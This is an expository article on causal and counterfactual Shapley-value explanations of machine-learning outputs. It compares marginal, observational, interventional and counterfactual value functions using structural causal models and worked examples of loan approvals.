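# Counterfactual value functions and local causal explanations of model outputs

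## Background: causal models, counterfactuals and Shapley values

A local explanation of a machine-learning model accounts for one output, such as why the model approved an applicant's loan or flagged a scan. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Researchers usually attempt both by feature attribution, which scores each input feature for its influence, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) note in *Explaining by Removing*. Local scores apply to one input and do not describe the model in general, so the same feature can score high for one person and zero for another.

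Many attribution methods are additive. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the SHAP method, writes an output as a base number φ₀ plus one number φᵢ for each feature i. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) takes the base to be the model's average prediction, so the attributions sum to the output f(x) minus this average. If a credit model's scores average 0.50 and one applicant gets 0.80, the attributions for that applicant's features sum to 0.30.

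There are infinitely many ways to write 0.30 as a sum, so arithmetic alone does not settle how to divide it, and published methods give different answers. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. After surveying the field, they conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, which users rarely see.

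### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is the most common rule for dividing the total. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) calls it the de facto standard for explaining models. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for games in which players can form teams, or coalitions. Each possible coalition S has a payoff v(S), and the problem is how much to give each player when all n play together. In model explanation, the players are features.

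Line the players up in some order and let them join one at a time. Credit each with the change in v at the moment of joining. This credit depends on the order, since a player who adds a lot to an empty room may add nothing once a similar player is already there, so average it over all n! orders. Collecting the orders in which the same coalition S stands ahead of player i gives the Shapley value:

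φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all coalitions S that do not contain i.

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Those members can stand in |S|! different orders, and the players behind i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. With two features there are only two orders in all, and the formula shrinks to

φ₁ = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1,2}) − v({2}) ].

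Efficiency means that the attributions sum to v(N) − v(∅), where N is the set of all features and ∅ the empty set. Heskes and colleagues point out that this holds because, in any single order, each gain starts where the previous one ended, so the gains sum to the last value minus the first. Averaging over orders doesn't change that total. The dummy property gives zero to a feature that never changes v, whichever coalition it joins. Symmetry gives equal credit to two features that contribute equally to every coalition. Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the separate attributions. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four properties. Shapley used three axioms, according to the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Shapley value*. The efficiency axiom there applies to any coalition that accounts for the whole payoff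 by itself, so it also covers dummies.

All of these properties concern v. A dummy is a feature that never changes v. The dummies may or may not be the same features that the model's formula ignores, depending on the choice of v.

We have to choose the value function v because a model does not fully specify it. In an economic game, the payoffs are given, such as what a firm earns with a particular group of workers. A model computes f(x) from a complete list of inputs, but a coalition is an incomplete list. For example, a credit model that expects age, income and debt has no output for income alone. If we leave the other columns blank, the software either stops or fills something in. So f directly supplies only v(N) = f(x), which is one of the 1,024 values the Shapley formula needs for ten features.

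The other 1,023 subsets of features require a convention for handling absent features. Lundberg and Lee substitute an expected output because most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing inputs. Covert and colleagues identified 26 explanation methods that work by removing features. Some insert zeros or default values, some blur part of an image, many average over a distribution of replacement values, and a few train a separate model for every subset. The rule for handling absent features defines the value function. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each way of filling in the absent features.

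Some of these conventions involve only the model, while others involve the world the inputs come from, where changing one feature can change another. Stating the second kind precisely requires a causal model.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations that computes each variable from its direct causes and a noise term. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four parts:

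- U, the noise terms, whose values come from outside the model;
- V, the variables that the model accounts for;
- F, a set of functions, one for each variable in V, which computes that variable from some of the others and some of the noise;
- P(U), a probability distribution over the noise.

All the randomness in the model comes from P(U), the distribution of the noise terms. Once the noise terms have values, the equations determine every other variable, provided that no variable causes itself through other variables. A unit is one complete setting u of the noise terms. It represents one individual with everything unobserved about them, such as talent, luck or an undiagnosed illness. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) uses the same terms to distinguish explaining a system from explaining a single event. It treats the full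 SCM as the global explanation of a system, while a single event belongs to a particular world, which consists of a model and one unit.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the definition with two dice. We observe only their sum X = U1 + U2 and their difference Y = U1 − U2, not the dice themselves. A unit is one roll. The difference is zero in 6 of the 36 equally likely rolls. Once we observe that the sum is 2, we know that the difference is zero, because only a pair of ones adds up to 2.

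If the person announcing the results reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, that is an intervention, which the do-operator represents as do(X = 2). We compute its effect by replacing the equation for X with the constant 2 and keeping the other equations and P(U) as they were. The equation for Y does not contain X, so the chance of a zero difference is still one in six under the intervention, whereas observing X = 2 raises it to 1.

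Y_x(u) is the value that Y takes for unit u when we replace the equation for X with the constant x. The distribution of Y_x(u) over all units is P(Y | do(X = x)).

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) gives a more everyday example, a model of salaries in which age influences education. Learning that an employee has a degree therefore changes the best guess of the employee's age, but giving the employee a degree does not change their age.

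### Observing, intervening and counterfactuals

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed this framework, sorts causal questions into three levels. A short note, *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, gives examples of each. The first level is observation, for example what we can learn about a disease from a symptom. The second is intervention, for example whether a headache will go away if the sufferer takes an aspirin. The third is counterfactual, for example whether the aspirin was what cured the headache, once the sufferer has taken it and the headache has gone.

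Conclusions about the same thing can differ greatly between levels. Bareinboim and colleagues construct an SCM for a drug and a disease in which a quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease. Nearly all of the resistant patients show a certain symptom, and none of the others do. Doctors usually prescribe the drug to patients with the symptom and withhold it from those without. All resistant patients who take the drug survive, and all the others who take it die. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

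| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | What share of those who took the drug survived? | 74%, against 32% of those who did not take it |
| Intervening | What share would survive if everyone took it? | 25%, against 40% if no one took it |
| Counterfactual | Of those who went without it and died, what share would it have saved? | 2% |

The drug looks better in the observed figures than it is because doctors mostly give it to the people it helps. Giving it to everybody would kill the three quarters who lack resistance. The counterfactual figure covers only patients who went without the drug and died. Nearly all of them lack resistance, so they would have died with the drug too.

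No trial, however large, can measure that 2% directly, because nobody can go back and treat the patients who died. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all SCMs, data from one level leave questions at the higher levels undetermined. But if the SCM is known, including its functions and its noise distribution, counterfactuals can be computed from it.

### Abduction, action and prediction

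*Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) gives the computation in three steps. Let e be the evidence about the actual case, and suppose the question is what Y would have been had X been x.

1. **Abduction.** Update the noise distribution P(u) to P(u | e). With deterministic equations this means striking out every unit that would not have produced the evidence, then rescaling the probabilities of the remaining units so that they sum to 1.
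2. **Action.** Replace the equation for X by the constant x, as the do-operator prescribes.
3. **Prediction.** Run the modified equations on the remaining units and read off the probability of each value of Y.

An ordinary intervention skips abduction and applies only the last two steps, action and prediction, to the whole population. A counterfactual is about a particular individual, so in abduction we first use the evidence to infer that individual's hidden circumstances. We then keep those circumstances fixed when we change X.

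*Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) illustrates how much this can matter with an example about fire. A fire starts if there is oxygen in the room and someone strikes a match. Suppose a single fair coin flip determines whether both are present or neither is. Intervening to strike a match then starts a fire half the time, because there is oxygen half the time. Now suppose we observe that there is currently no fire. Abduction rules out the state in which both are present, leaving only the state without oxygen, where striking a match would not have started a fire. The probability of fire under the intervention therefore falls from 1/2 to 0.

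Pearl's second version of the example shows why the evidence needs to be stated carefully. Two independent coin flips determine whether there is a lit match and whether there is oxygen, and the answer is 1/3. The absence of fire rules out one of four equally likely states, and one of the remaining three has oxygen. This is correct if the absence of fire is the only evidence. But Pearl presents 1/3 as the "probability of sufficiency", which the same paper defines as conditional on there being no fire *and* no lit match. Given both facts, the answer is again 1/2, because a room without a lit match doesn't burn whether or not it has oxygen, so the absence of fire is not evidence about the oxygen.

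Abduction also doesn't have to identify a single unit. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) states the three steps for loan applicants and explicitly allows more than one noise value to fit the record. The counterfactual then has a probability rather than a yes-or-no answer.

Another lending paper, *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), compares the individual-level effect for one applicant denied credit with two coarser effects. The average treatment effect averages over all the noise in the population, while the conditional average effect averages only over people with the same observed characteristics. To compute the individual effect, one infers the noise from the applicant's full record, including the denial, and holds that noise fixed while changing the cause. An experimenter planning a trial cannot include the outcome in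 the evidence because it has not happened yet.

### A loan example

Two features are enough to see the machinery at work. X1 records whether a person took a training course (1) or not (0), and X2 whether the person has a high income (1) or a low one (0). A lender's model approves a loan exactly when income is high, so its formula is f(x1, x2) = x2, and Y = 1 means approval. A fair coin decided who took the course. What the course does for income depends on the person:

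| Type of person | Share | Income without the course | Income with the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1/4 | high | high |
| If trained | 1/2 | low | high |
| Never | 1/4 | low | low |

As an SCM, this has two independent noise terms. U1 is the coin and U2 is the type. The equations are:

- X1 = U1;
- X2 = 1 if U2 is "always", or if U2 is "if trained" and X1 = 1, and otherwise X2 = 0;
- Y = X2.

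A unit is a coin result together with a type, so there are six units. The lender sees X1 and X2 but not the type.

Applicants A and B both have high incomes and got the loan, but only A took the course. The model treats them identically because its formula uses income (X2) and ignores the course (X1), so changing X1 in the input would alter neither decision. The course can still have mattered to an approval, because outside the model it can raise a person's income. The counterfactual to compute is therefore whether this person would have got the loan had X1 been different, including any resulting change in income.

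We start with A, for whom the evidence is X1 = 1, X2 = 1 and Y = 1. In the abduction step, this evidence rules out the "never" type, who would have a low income even after the course, and every unit in which the coin went the other way. Two units remain: "always" with the course, which had prior probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and "if trained" with the course, which had 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Rescaled to sum to 1, these probabilities become 1/3 and 2/3. In the action step, we replace the coin's equation with X1 = 0 and leave the equations for income and approval unchanged. In the prediction step, we compute the outcome for each unit. The "always" unit keeps its high income and its loan, while the "if trained" unit drops to a low income and the model rejects its application. Without the course, A would therefore have lost the loan with probability 2/3. Pearl calls this kind of probability the probability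 of necessity, which is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred.

B's record is more informative because a high income without the course fits only the "always" type, so abduction leaves a single unit with probability 1. Setting X1 = 1 keeps the income high and the loan approved, so the course would certainly have made no difference for B.

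A's probability of 2/3 reflects what A's record leaves unknown. The model has no randomness in A's counterfactual outcome, so for A the loss of the loan is either certain or impossible. Further evidence, such as a reliable account of what A earned before the course, could move the probability to 0 or 1. The figure also depends on the shares in the table, which the example stipulates.

If everyone in the population took the course, the model would approve three quarters of them, and if no one did, it would approve one quarter. The average effect of the course on approval is therefore 1/2, which is neither A's figure nor B's.

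## What an interventional value function measures

In the loan example, the course raises the approval rate by 1/2 on average, but that figure doesn't explain any individual's approval. To explain A's approval, we have to divide credit between the course and the income. To apply the Shapley formula, we need a value for every coalition of features. Most of the debate over how to assign these values concerns three value functions. All three fix the features in the coalition at the individual's actual values but differ in how they fill in the other features.

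### Three ways to fill in the missing features

In the salary model of Parafita and colleagues, age influences education and education influences seniority. Suppose an employee has a degree and the coalition contains only education. To compute v({education}), we fix education at "degree" and need ages and seniorities to feed into the model with it.

- The observational value function is v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. It averages the model's output over the employees who really do have a degree, with whatever ages and seniorities those people have.
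- The marginal value function is v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. It draws ages and seniorities from all employees, with or without a degree.
- The interventional value function is v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]. It is the average after everyone receives a degree. Ages stay as they were, while seniorities shift to what they would be in a workforce where everyone had a degree.

In the third formula Y stands for whatever we want to explain. If that is a model's output, then Y = f(X).

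Parafita and colleagues object to the observational function because it lets ages respond to the degree, and to the marginal function because it ignores education's effect on seniority. The marginal function can also describe people who could not exist. In census data, for example, it can combine the marital status "never married" with the relationship "husband" (Frye, Rowat and Feige, *Asymmetric Shapley values*, 2020). Such people are absent from the model's training data, so its output for them may mean very little.

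If a model's output depends only on its inputs, all three functions give the average output when the coalition is empty and f(x) when it contains every feature. The attributions therefore have the same total under all three, and the choice of function affects only how that total is divided among the features. The functions also agree for every other coalition if the features neither influence one another nor have common causes, which is rare in practice.

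### Two functions called "interventional"

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with observational expectations. These are hard to compute, so they used marginal expectations as an approximation, assuming that the features are independent. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that this was a mistake because the marginal expectation was already the right quantity. Their reason was causal, since intervening on the model's inputs gives the marginal expectation. Much of the literature has since called the marginal function "interventional".

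Heskes and colleagues wanted to use the do-operator for the other function, in which the features affect one another. The name "interventional" was already taken, so they chose "causal Shapley values". Usage is still split. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes the interventional value function as the most common one and gives the marginal formula for it, and the survey by Sarpong and Commey labels that formula "marginal (interventional)". But Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, use "interventional value function" for E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)].

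Using "interventional" for both functions can turn a true statement into a false one. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states that only the interventional variant guarantees a Shapley value of zero for a feature that never changes the prediction. This is true of the marginal function, which the paper defines, but false of the function with the do-operator, as the loan example will show. Calling the first function "marginal" and keeping "interventional" for the second avoids the problem.

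### Typing in a number and changing a fact

The dispute between Janzing and colleagues and Heskes and colleagues is about what we intervene on. In the account that Janzing and colleagues give, every feature exists twice. There is the true feature, such as a person's actual income, and there is the input, the number that someone enters into the algorithm. Normally the input is a copy of the true feature. An intervention overwrites the input and leaves the person alone. Typing a different income into a form doesn't alter the number in the savings field, so the other inputs keep the joint distribution they had before, including any correlations among themselves. Hence

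E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

and the interventional function reduces to the marginal one. The only causal knowledge this requires is that a program's inputs cause its output. Nobody has to draw a causal graph of incomes and savings, which is a considerable practical advantage.

Heskes and colleagues accept the derivation but do not split each feature in two. They treat the model's inputs as facts about the world, so setting one input also changes the inputs it causes. Their value function is v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], where the do-operator acts on the person or the day, not on the form.

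Heskes and colleagues compare marginal and causal Shapley values on bike rentals in Washington, D.C., using a model they trained on the long-term trend, the season and the weather. Two days in 2012, 10 October and 3 December, had nearly the same temperature, about 13 degrees Celsius, and nearly the same predicted number of rentals, 6,117 and 6,241. Marginal Shapley values explain both days in much the same way, mostly by temperature. Causal Shapley values also attribute part of the prediction to the season, so they explain the two days differently. Heskes and colleagues prefer this because people tend to explain an event by comparing it with a more normal alternative, and 13 degrees is cool for October but warm for December. They add that user studies would have to confirm whether such explanations suit practitioners.

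*Shapley Explanations*, a review of these methods, describes the disagreement as one between two levels of explanation. A model-level explanation treats inputs as numbers that can be set freely, while a world-level explanation treats them as facts about the world that cause one another. The review's example is a model that predicts loan defaults from loan amount, income and savings. An applicant might ask what would happen if they resubmitted the form with a higher income, or what would happen if they actually earned more. If the applicant always saves a fixed share of their income, earning more would also raise their savings, so the two answers can differ. The marginal function suits the first question and the interventional function suits the second.

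I find it hard to see what is left of the dispute at the level of theory once the questions are separate.

The remaining practical issue is which of the two questions a reader has in mind when looking at a list of attributions. If the software doesn't name its value function, the reader has to guess which one it used.

### Credit for a feature that the model never reads

The lender's formula in the loan example uses income and ignores the course. The two camps argue most about whether the course may still receive credit for an approval. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish several senses in which a feature can be irrelevant. A feature is functionally irrelevant if the model's formula does not depend on it anywhere, and causally irrelevant if setting it to different values never changes the distribution of the outcome. The course is functionally but not causally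 irrelevant to the lender's decisions, because it raises some people's incomes. Raskutti and colleagues hold that which sense is correct depends on the scientific question.

The case against crediting features that the model doesn't use starts from examples where such credit looks absurd. Janzing and colleagues take the model f(x1, x2) = x1 with two binary features that are always equal and are 1 half the time. For the input (1, 1), the observational function gives v({2}) = 1, because knowing x2 reveals x1. The second feature then receives a Shapley value of 1/4, even though it does not appear in the formula for f. With the marginal function, its Shapley value is zero.

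*Shapley Explanations* recounts an example from Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly that puts the same objection in terms of fairness. A moving company uses a model that selects applicants by gender alone. Because gender correlates with the ability to lift heavy things, the observational function gives part of the credit to lifting ability, which makes the model look less discriminatory than it is.

Both examples count against the observational function, but much less against the interventional one. Making an applicant stronger does not change their gender, so under the do-operator lifting ability gets zero credit in the company's model. In the example with two equal features, the credit for x2 depends on why they are equal. If x1 causes x2, or a third variable causes both, setting x2 does not change x1, so x2 gets zero credit. It gets 1/4 only if x2 causes x1.

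Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with four causal models that share one joint distribution of X1 and X2. X1 causes X2 in the first model, X2 causes X1 in the second, they have a common cause in the third, and they influence each other in the fourth. The predictor uses only X2. Marginal values give X1 no credit in any of the models, and observational values give it the same credit in all of them. Interventional values give X1 credit only when it causes X2 or the two influence each other, because only then would changing X1 change the prediction.

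So the disagreement is about features that the model does not read but that cause something it does read. *Shapley Explanations* cites work on auditing home-loan models that do not use race but do use the applicant's zip code, which can stand in for race. An auditor looking for this indirect influence wants race to receive credit. Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi worry that people will see the credit and conclude that the model itself uses the protected feature.

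Heskes and colleagues split each attribution into a direct and an indirect part, which helps guard against both errors. The direct part is the change in the average prediction when we replace a feature's value without changing the distribution of the other missing features. The indirect part comes from the shift in that distribution. A feature the model never reads has a direct part of zero, so an auditor who sees both parts can tell that race affects the prediction only through other inputs.

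### Attributions for the two loan applicants

For A, who has a high income and took the course, the four values of the interventional function are:

- v(∅) = 0.5, the approval rate in the population as it is;
- v({course}) = 0.75, the approval rate if everyone took the course;
- v({income}) = 1, because the model approves everyone with a high income;
- v({course, income}) = 1.

The formula for two features then gives

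φ(course) = ½ (0.75 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.125,

φ(income) = ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.75) = 0.375.

For B, only v({course}) changes. B did not take the course, so v({course}) is the approval rate if nobody took it, 0.25. The course gets ½ (0.25 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = −0.125, and income gets ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.25) = 0.625. In both cases the attributions sum to 0.5, the difference between an approval (1) and the average approval rate (0.5). The course's credit is entirely indirect, and income's is entirely direct.

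| Method | A: course | A: income | B: course | B: income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Observational | 0.125 | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.625 |
| Interventional | 0.125 | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.625 |
| Asymmetric (course first) | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

The observational and interventional rows match because a coin flip determines who takes the course, so the people who took it are a fair sample of everyone. The rows differ for a second lender, who approves exactly those applicants who took the course and ignores income. Three quarters of the people with high incomes took the course, so the observational function has v({income}) = 0.75 and gives A's income a credit of 0.125. Raising someone's income does not change whether they took the course, so the interventional function gives A's income a credit of zero.

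Taking the course raises the first lender's approval rate from 0.5 to 0.75, but A gets interventional credit for only half of that rise because the Shapley value averages over both orders. When income joins first, we have already fixed it at "high", so the course adds nothing, since it affects the decision only through income.

Frye and colleagues avoid this by dropping the symmetry axiom. Their asymmetric Shapley values can use only the orders in which known causes come before their effects. When the course always comes first, A gets 0.25 for it and B gets −0.25. On census data, they measure how much each feature contributes to the accuracy of a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Sex has a fairly small symmetric value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts features later in the order, such as occupation and working hours.

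Asymmetric Shapley values have two drawbacks. Frye and colleagues keep the observational value function, so a feature can still receive credit for a correlation produced by a hidden common cause. Asymmetric values can also change abruptly for no good reason, as Heskes and colleagues show with a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/4. If we declare that the first feature causes the second with an effect of strength zero, the data don't change, but the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2.

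### Averages over strangers

B would have got the loan with or without the course, so not taking it did not count against B. The attribution of −0.125 for the course wrongly suggests that it did.

The number is negative because of other people's outcomes. To compute v({course}) for B, we withhold the course from the entire population. Only the quarter who are "always" types then get the loan, so the value is 1/4. But B did not take the course and was approved, so a value function about B would give v({course}) = 1.

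A's values also average over types that A cannot be. The 0.75 for A's course includes the "never" types, which A's record rules out. The value for income alone averages over all types as well, but including the other types doesn't change the result in this example because the lender approves every type once income is high.

The value v(S) depends on the individual only through x_S, the values of the features in the coalition. The do-operator sets those features to x_S, and the noise keeps its population distribution P(U). The calculation does not use the person's other features or outcome to update that distribution. Two people who took the course therefore have the same v({course}), even if one got the loan and the other did not.

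If we set students' income and tutoring time, the formula gives the average admission chance over all students after that change. This is easy to forget when putting the formula into words. Witter and colleagues, for example, say it can answer how the admission chances of "this student" would change if we set the student's income and tutoring time. The formula better matches another of their questions, which asks for the expected pain level of patients in general if they receive prednisone and have to stop smoking.

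### From the model's output to the outcome itself

An interventional value function can also be applied to a real-world outcome when there is no model to explain. In *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022) describe a video streaming company that wants to know what makes customers stay. Discounts, bugs and sales calls all play a part, but the outcome is produced by a real-world process, so the company cannot feed in arbitrary inputs and read off the result. Jung and colleagues use the value function E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] with the real outcome as Y, and call the results do-Shapley values. Heskes and colleagues use the same formula for a model's output, and later work has made it practical to compute for larger causal graphs.

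Jung and colleagues also justify the formula with four axioms. The contributions must sum to E[Y | do(x)], with Y shifted so that E[Y] = 0. A feature that is causally irrelevant in every context gets zero. Two features with the same causal effect in every context get equal contributions. Finally, the sum of the contributions in any coalition should approximate, by weighted least squares, the effect of setting that coalition's features. They prove that only do-Shapley values satisfy all four axioms, even among measures that use other value functions. This is a strong result, but the first axiom already assumes that the quantity to divide is a population average, so the proof cannot establish whether that average is the right target for explaining one person's outcome.

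Explaining the real outcome instead of the model's output can change the attributions completely. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows this with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Both diabetes and the carbohydrates in the breakfast raise the reading, and a model predicts diabetes from the reading and the carbohydrates. Neither feature causes diabetes, so the do-Shapley values for the disease are zero for both, but causal Shapley values for the model's prediction give a large breakfast negative credit, as if it protected against diabetes.

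Martin and Haufe call this negative credit false. It is false about the disease, but it describes the model correctly. Under their approximate formula, a person with a glucose reading of 130 has about a 99% probability of diabetes after eating 20 units of carbohydrate, but less than 0.1% after eating 100 units, because the large breakfast accounts for the high reading. A good model therefore has to lower its prediction when the breakfast was large.

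Their own proposal is for researchers who want to know which features carry information about a target, including features that the target causes. It defines the importance of feature j in the context of a set S as

E[Y | X_j, do(X_S)] − E[Y | do(X_S)],

and averages this over contexts with the usual Shapley weights. We observe the feature under study and intervene on the others. Setting the glucose level by hand cuts its connection to both breakfast and diabetes, so the breakfast no longer tells us anything about the disease and gets zero, while glucose keeps its importance. In return, we lose efficiency. The formula treats feature j differently from the features in S, so there is no single function v behind it, and the values need not sum to the difference between a prediction and the average. cc-Shapley values measure importance, but they do not divide up an outcome.

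### The gap between the average and the actual outcome

Parafita and colleagues point out that do-Shapley values sum to E[Y | do(x)] − E[Y], not to y − E[Y], where y is the individual's actual outcome. The two differ when the outcome is noisy, because fixing every feature still leaves the noise in the equation for Y, and the value function averages over it.

We can see the gap by adding savings to the loan example. Suppose that each person's savings a year later, in thousands of dollars, are

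Y = 2 + 4 × X2 + noise,

where the noise has an average of zero and is independent of everything else. Half of the population has a high income, so average savings are 4. People with A's features save 6 on average, but A has saved 9. The do-Shapley values are four times the earlier ones, 0.5 for the course and 1.5 for income, and they sum to 2. A is 5 above the average, so 3 of the 5 have no explanation. Someone else with the same features might have saved only 1. That person would receive the same attributions, 0.5 and 1.5, as an explanation for being 3 *below* the average.

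Parafita and colleagues conclude that explaining a particular outcome requires some kind of counterfactual value function, which they leave to future work. As a partial remedy, they propose adding the noise term of Y to the game as an extra player. The counterfactual Shapley values of Lee and colleagues are one candidate for this function.

Their theorem assumes that the noise is additive, so that Y = f(pa_Y) + E_Y, where pa_Y are the direct causes of Y and E_Y is its noise. It also assumes that Y is unconfounded, meaning that it shares no hidden cause with the other variables. Under these assumptions, the noise gets credit y − E[Y | pa_Y], each feature keeps the do-Shapley value it had before, and the total is y − E[Y], as required. In the savings example, A's noise gets 9 − 6 = 3, and the total is 0.5 + 1.5 + 3 = 5.

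The theorem holds because, under these assumptions, the noise adds the same amount no matter when we fix it. Fixing A's noise at 3 raises expected savings by 3 whether or not we have already fixed the course or the income, so the noise's average contribution over all orders is also 3. For the same reason, a feature's contribution doesn't depend on whether we fixed the noise before it.

This fails without additivity. If luck multiplied a person's savings, it would add more for people with high incomes, and the credit for luck and for income would depend on which was considered first. Additivity also rules out yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose that 90% of borrowers with high incomes repay a loan and 60% of the others do. Subtracting each group's average leaves 0.1 or −0.9 for the first group and 0.4 or −0.6 for the second, so the remainder depends on income and cannot be independent noise. A hidden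 common cause is a separate problem. If thrift raised both income and savings, the difference between A's savings and the average for A's income would no longer isolate the noise.

In practice, Parafita and colleagues fit a model to predict Y from its direct causes and credit the noise with the actual outcome minus the prediction. This requires no extra computation, but any error in the fitted model is also credited to the noise and so looks like chance.

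Subtracting the expected outcome from the actual one to recover A's noise is a limited form of abduction, because it infers only one noise term from A's record. The noise in the equations for the features, such as the hidden type that determines how a person's income responds to the course, keeps its population distribution, so A's 0.5 for the course still includes the "never" types.

Jung and colleagues note that if Y is the output of a deterministic model, then E[Y | do(x)] is f(x), so the attributions sum to the actual output minus the average. The lender's model is deterministic, and B's attributions sum to exactly 0.5. They still include −0.125 for a course that would have made no difference to B, because the averaging takes place inside the coalitions, and a correct total does not rule it out.

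## How a counterfactual value function is defined

The interventional function assigns the course a value of −0.125 for B because it averages over people who don't fit B's record. The natural remedy is to keep the same intervention but first use abduction to exclude units that don't fit the individual's record.

### Why the obvious candidate fails

For an individual with features x and outcome y, this remedy gives the value function

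v(S) = E[Y_{x_S} | x, y],

which is the outcome we would expect for this individual after setting the features in S to x_S. Try it on A with only the course in S. Abduction leaves two units, and A took the course in both. Setting the course to "taken" for someone who has already taken it changes nothing, so A still has a high income and still gets the loan. The value is 1. It is also 1 if S contains only income, both features or neither.

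The same thing happens with every model and every individual. Since v(S) equals y for all S, no feature changes v, and every Shapley value is zero. This follows from consistency, the principle that an intervention setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else. Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Probability of Root Cause*, describe consistency as a widely accepted axiom of causal inference, so giving it up is not an attractive way to save the candidate.

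If we leave the outcome out of the evidence, v(S) is still the same for every S, namely E[Y | x]. Leaving out some of the features as well can make v(S) vary with S, but it gives familiar value functions. If the only evidence is x_S, consistency turns E[Y_{x_S} | x_S] into E[Y | x_S], which is the observational value function. With no evidence, we get E[Y_{x_S}], the interventional one. As long as we set features to the values they already have, v(S) can differ between coalitions only if we ignore part of the individual's record.

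To use the whole record, we have to change the features to values the individual did not have, called the baseline. For A, we ask what would have happened without the course, or with a low income.

### Changing a set of features

Lee and colleagues start from a "why query", which consists of an SCM, the observed evidence e, the outcome Y = y that we want to explain, and the explanatory variables among which we divide the credit. They specify all of this because ordinary why-questions are ambiguous. Someone who asks why economic growth in the United States is 2% may have expected 5%, or may be comparing it with a country whose economy is shrinking, and the two comparisons call for different answers. For A, the outcome is the approval, the explanatory variables are the course and income, and the evidence consists of the values of all three.

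Now take two units. One, u, is the individual. The other, u′, is a person who supplies the baseline, and Z(u′) stands for that person's values of the features in a set Z. The natural total effect of Z is

NTE(Z, Y | u′ → u) = Y(u) − Y_{Z(u′)}(u).

We replace the individual's values for the features in Z with the other person's, keep the individual's own noise, use the equations to recompute the variables that depend on those features, and measure how far the outcome falls. Suppose the other person, u′, did not take the course. If A is an "if trained" type, giving A the course value of u′ lowers A's income and A loses the loan, so the effect is 1. The effect is 0 if A is an "always" type.

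Z has to be a set because changing one feature at a time can miss causes. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the grass is wet after it has rained and the sprinkler has been on. It would still be wet without the rain or without the sprinkler, so only changing both at once shows that they matter. Lee and colleagues prove that a unit's actual outcome and its natural total effects for every set and every baseline determine its outcome under any intervention on the explanatory variables.

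In practice we know neither unit exactly, so we average over both. The baseline person comes from the whole population, and the individual comes from the units that remain after abduction:

v(Z) = E[Y(u) − Y_{Z(u′)}(u)], with u′ drawn from P(U) and u from P(U | e).

In the counterfactual value function, the coalition Z contains the features that we change, whereas in the interventional function the coalition contains the features that we fix at their actual values. For a given game, the Shapley value is the same whether we count losses as features move to the baseline or gains as they move back, because reversing all the orders produces the same set of orders.

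The main text of Lee and colleagues' report draws both units in this average from P(U). Taken literally, that would ignore the evidence and give everyone the same attributions. In the loan example, these would all be zero, because swapping one random person's features for another's leaves the approval rate at 1/2. The definition clearly needs u to be drawn from the posterior, P(U | e), as it is in the proofs in the report's appendix. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) also uses the posterior when it restates the formula.

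### From sets of features to single features

Suppose that we have already changed the features in Z and now change one more, X. The generalized direct effect is the additional fall in the outcome:

GDE_Z(X) = Y_{Z(u′)}(u) − Y_{Z(u′), X(u′)}(u).

The marginal contribution of X that the Shapley formula requires is the natural total effect of Z and X together minus that of Z alone. The counterfactual Shapley value of X is the average of this contribution over all orders of the features, all baseline persons u′ and all units u that fit the evidence.

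The name "generalized direct effect" can mislead, because the quantity is a direct effect in the usual sense only when Z contains every feature through which X acts. When Z is empty, the generalized direct effect of the course includes its effect through income, because income is not held fixed.

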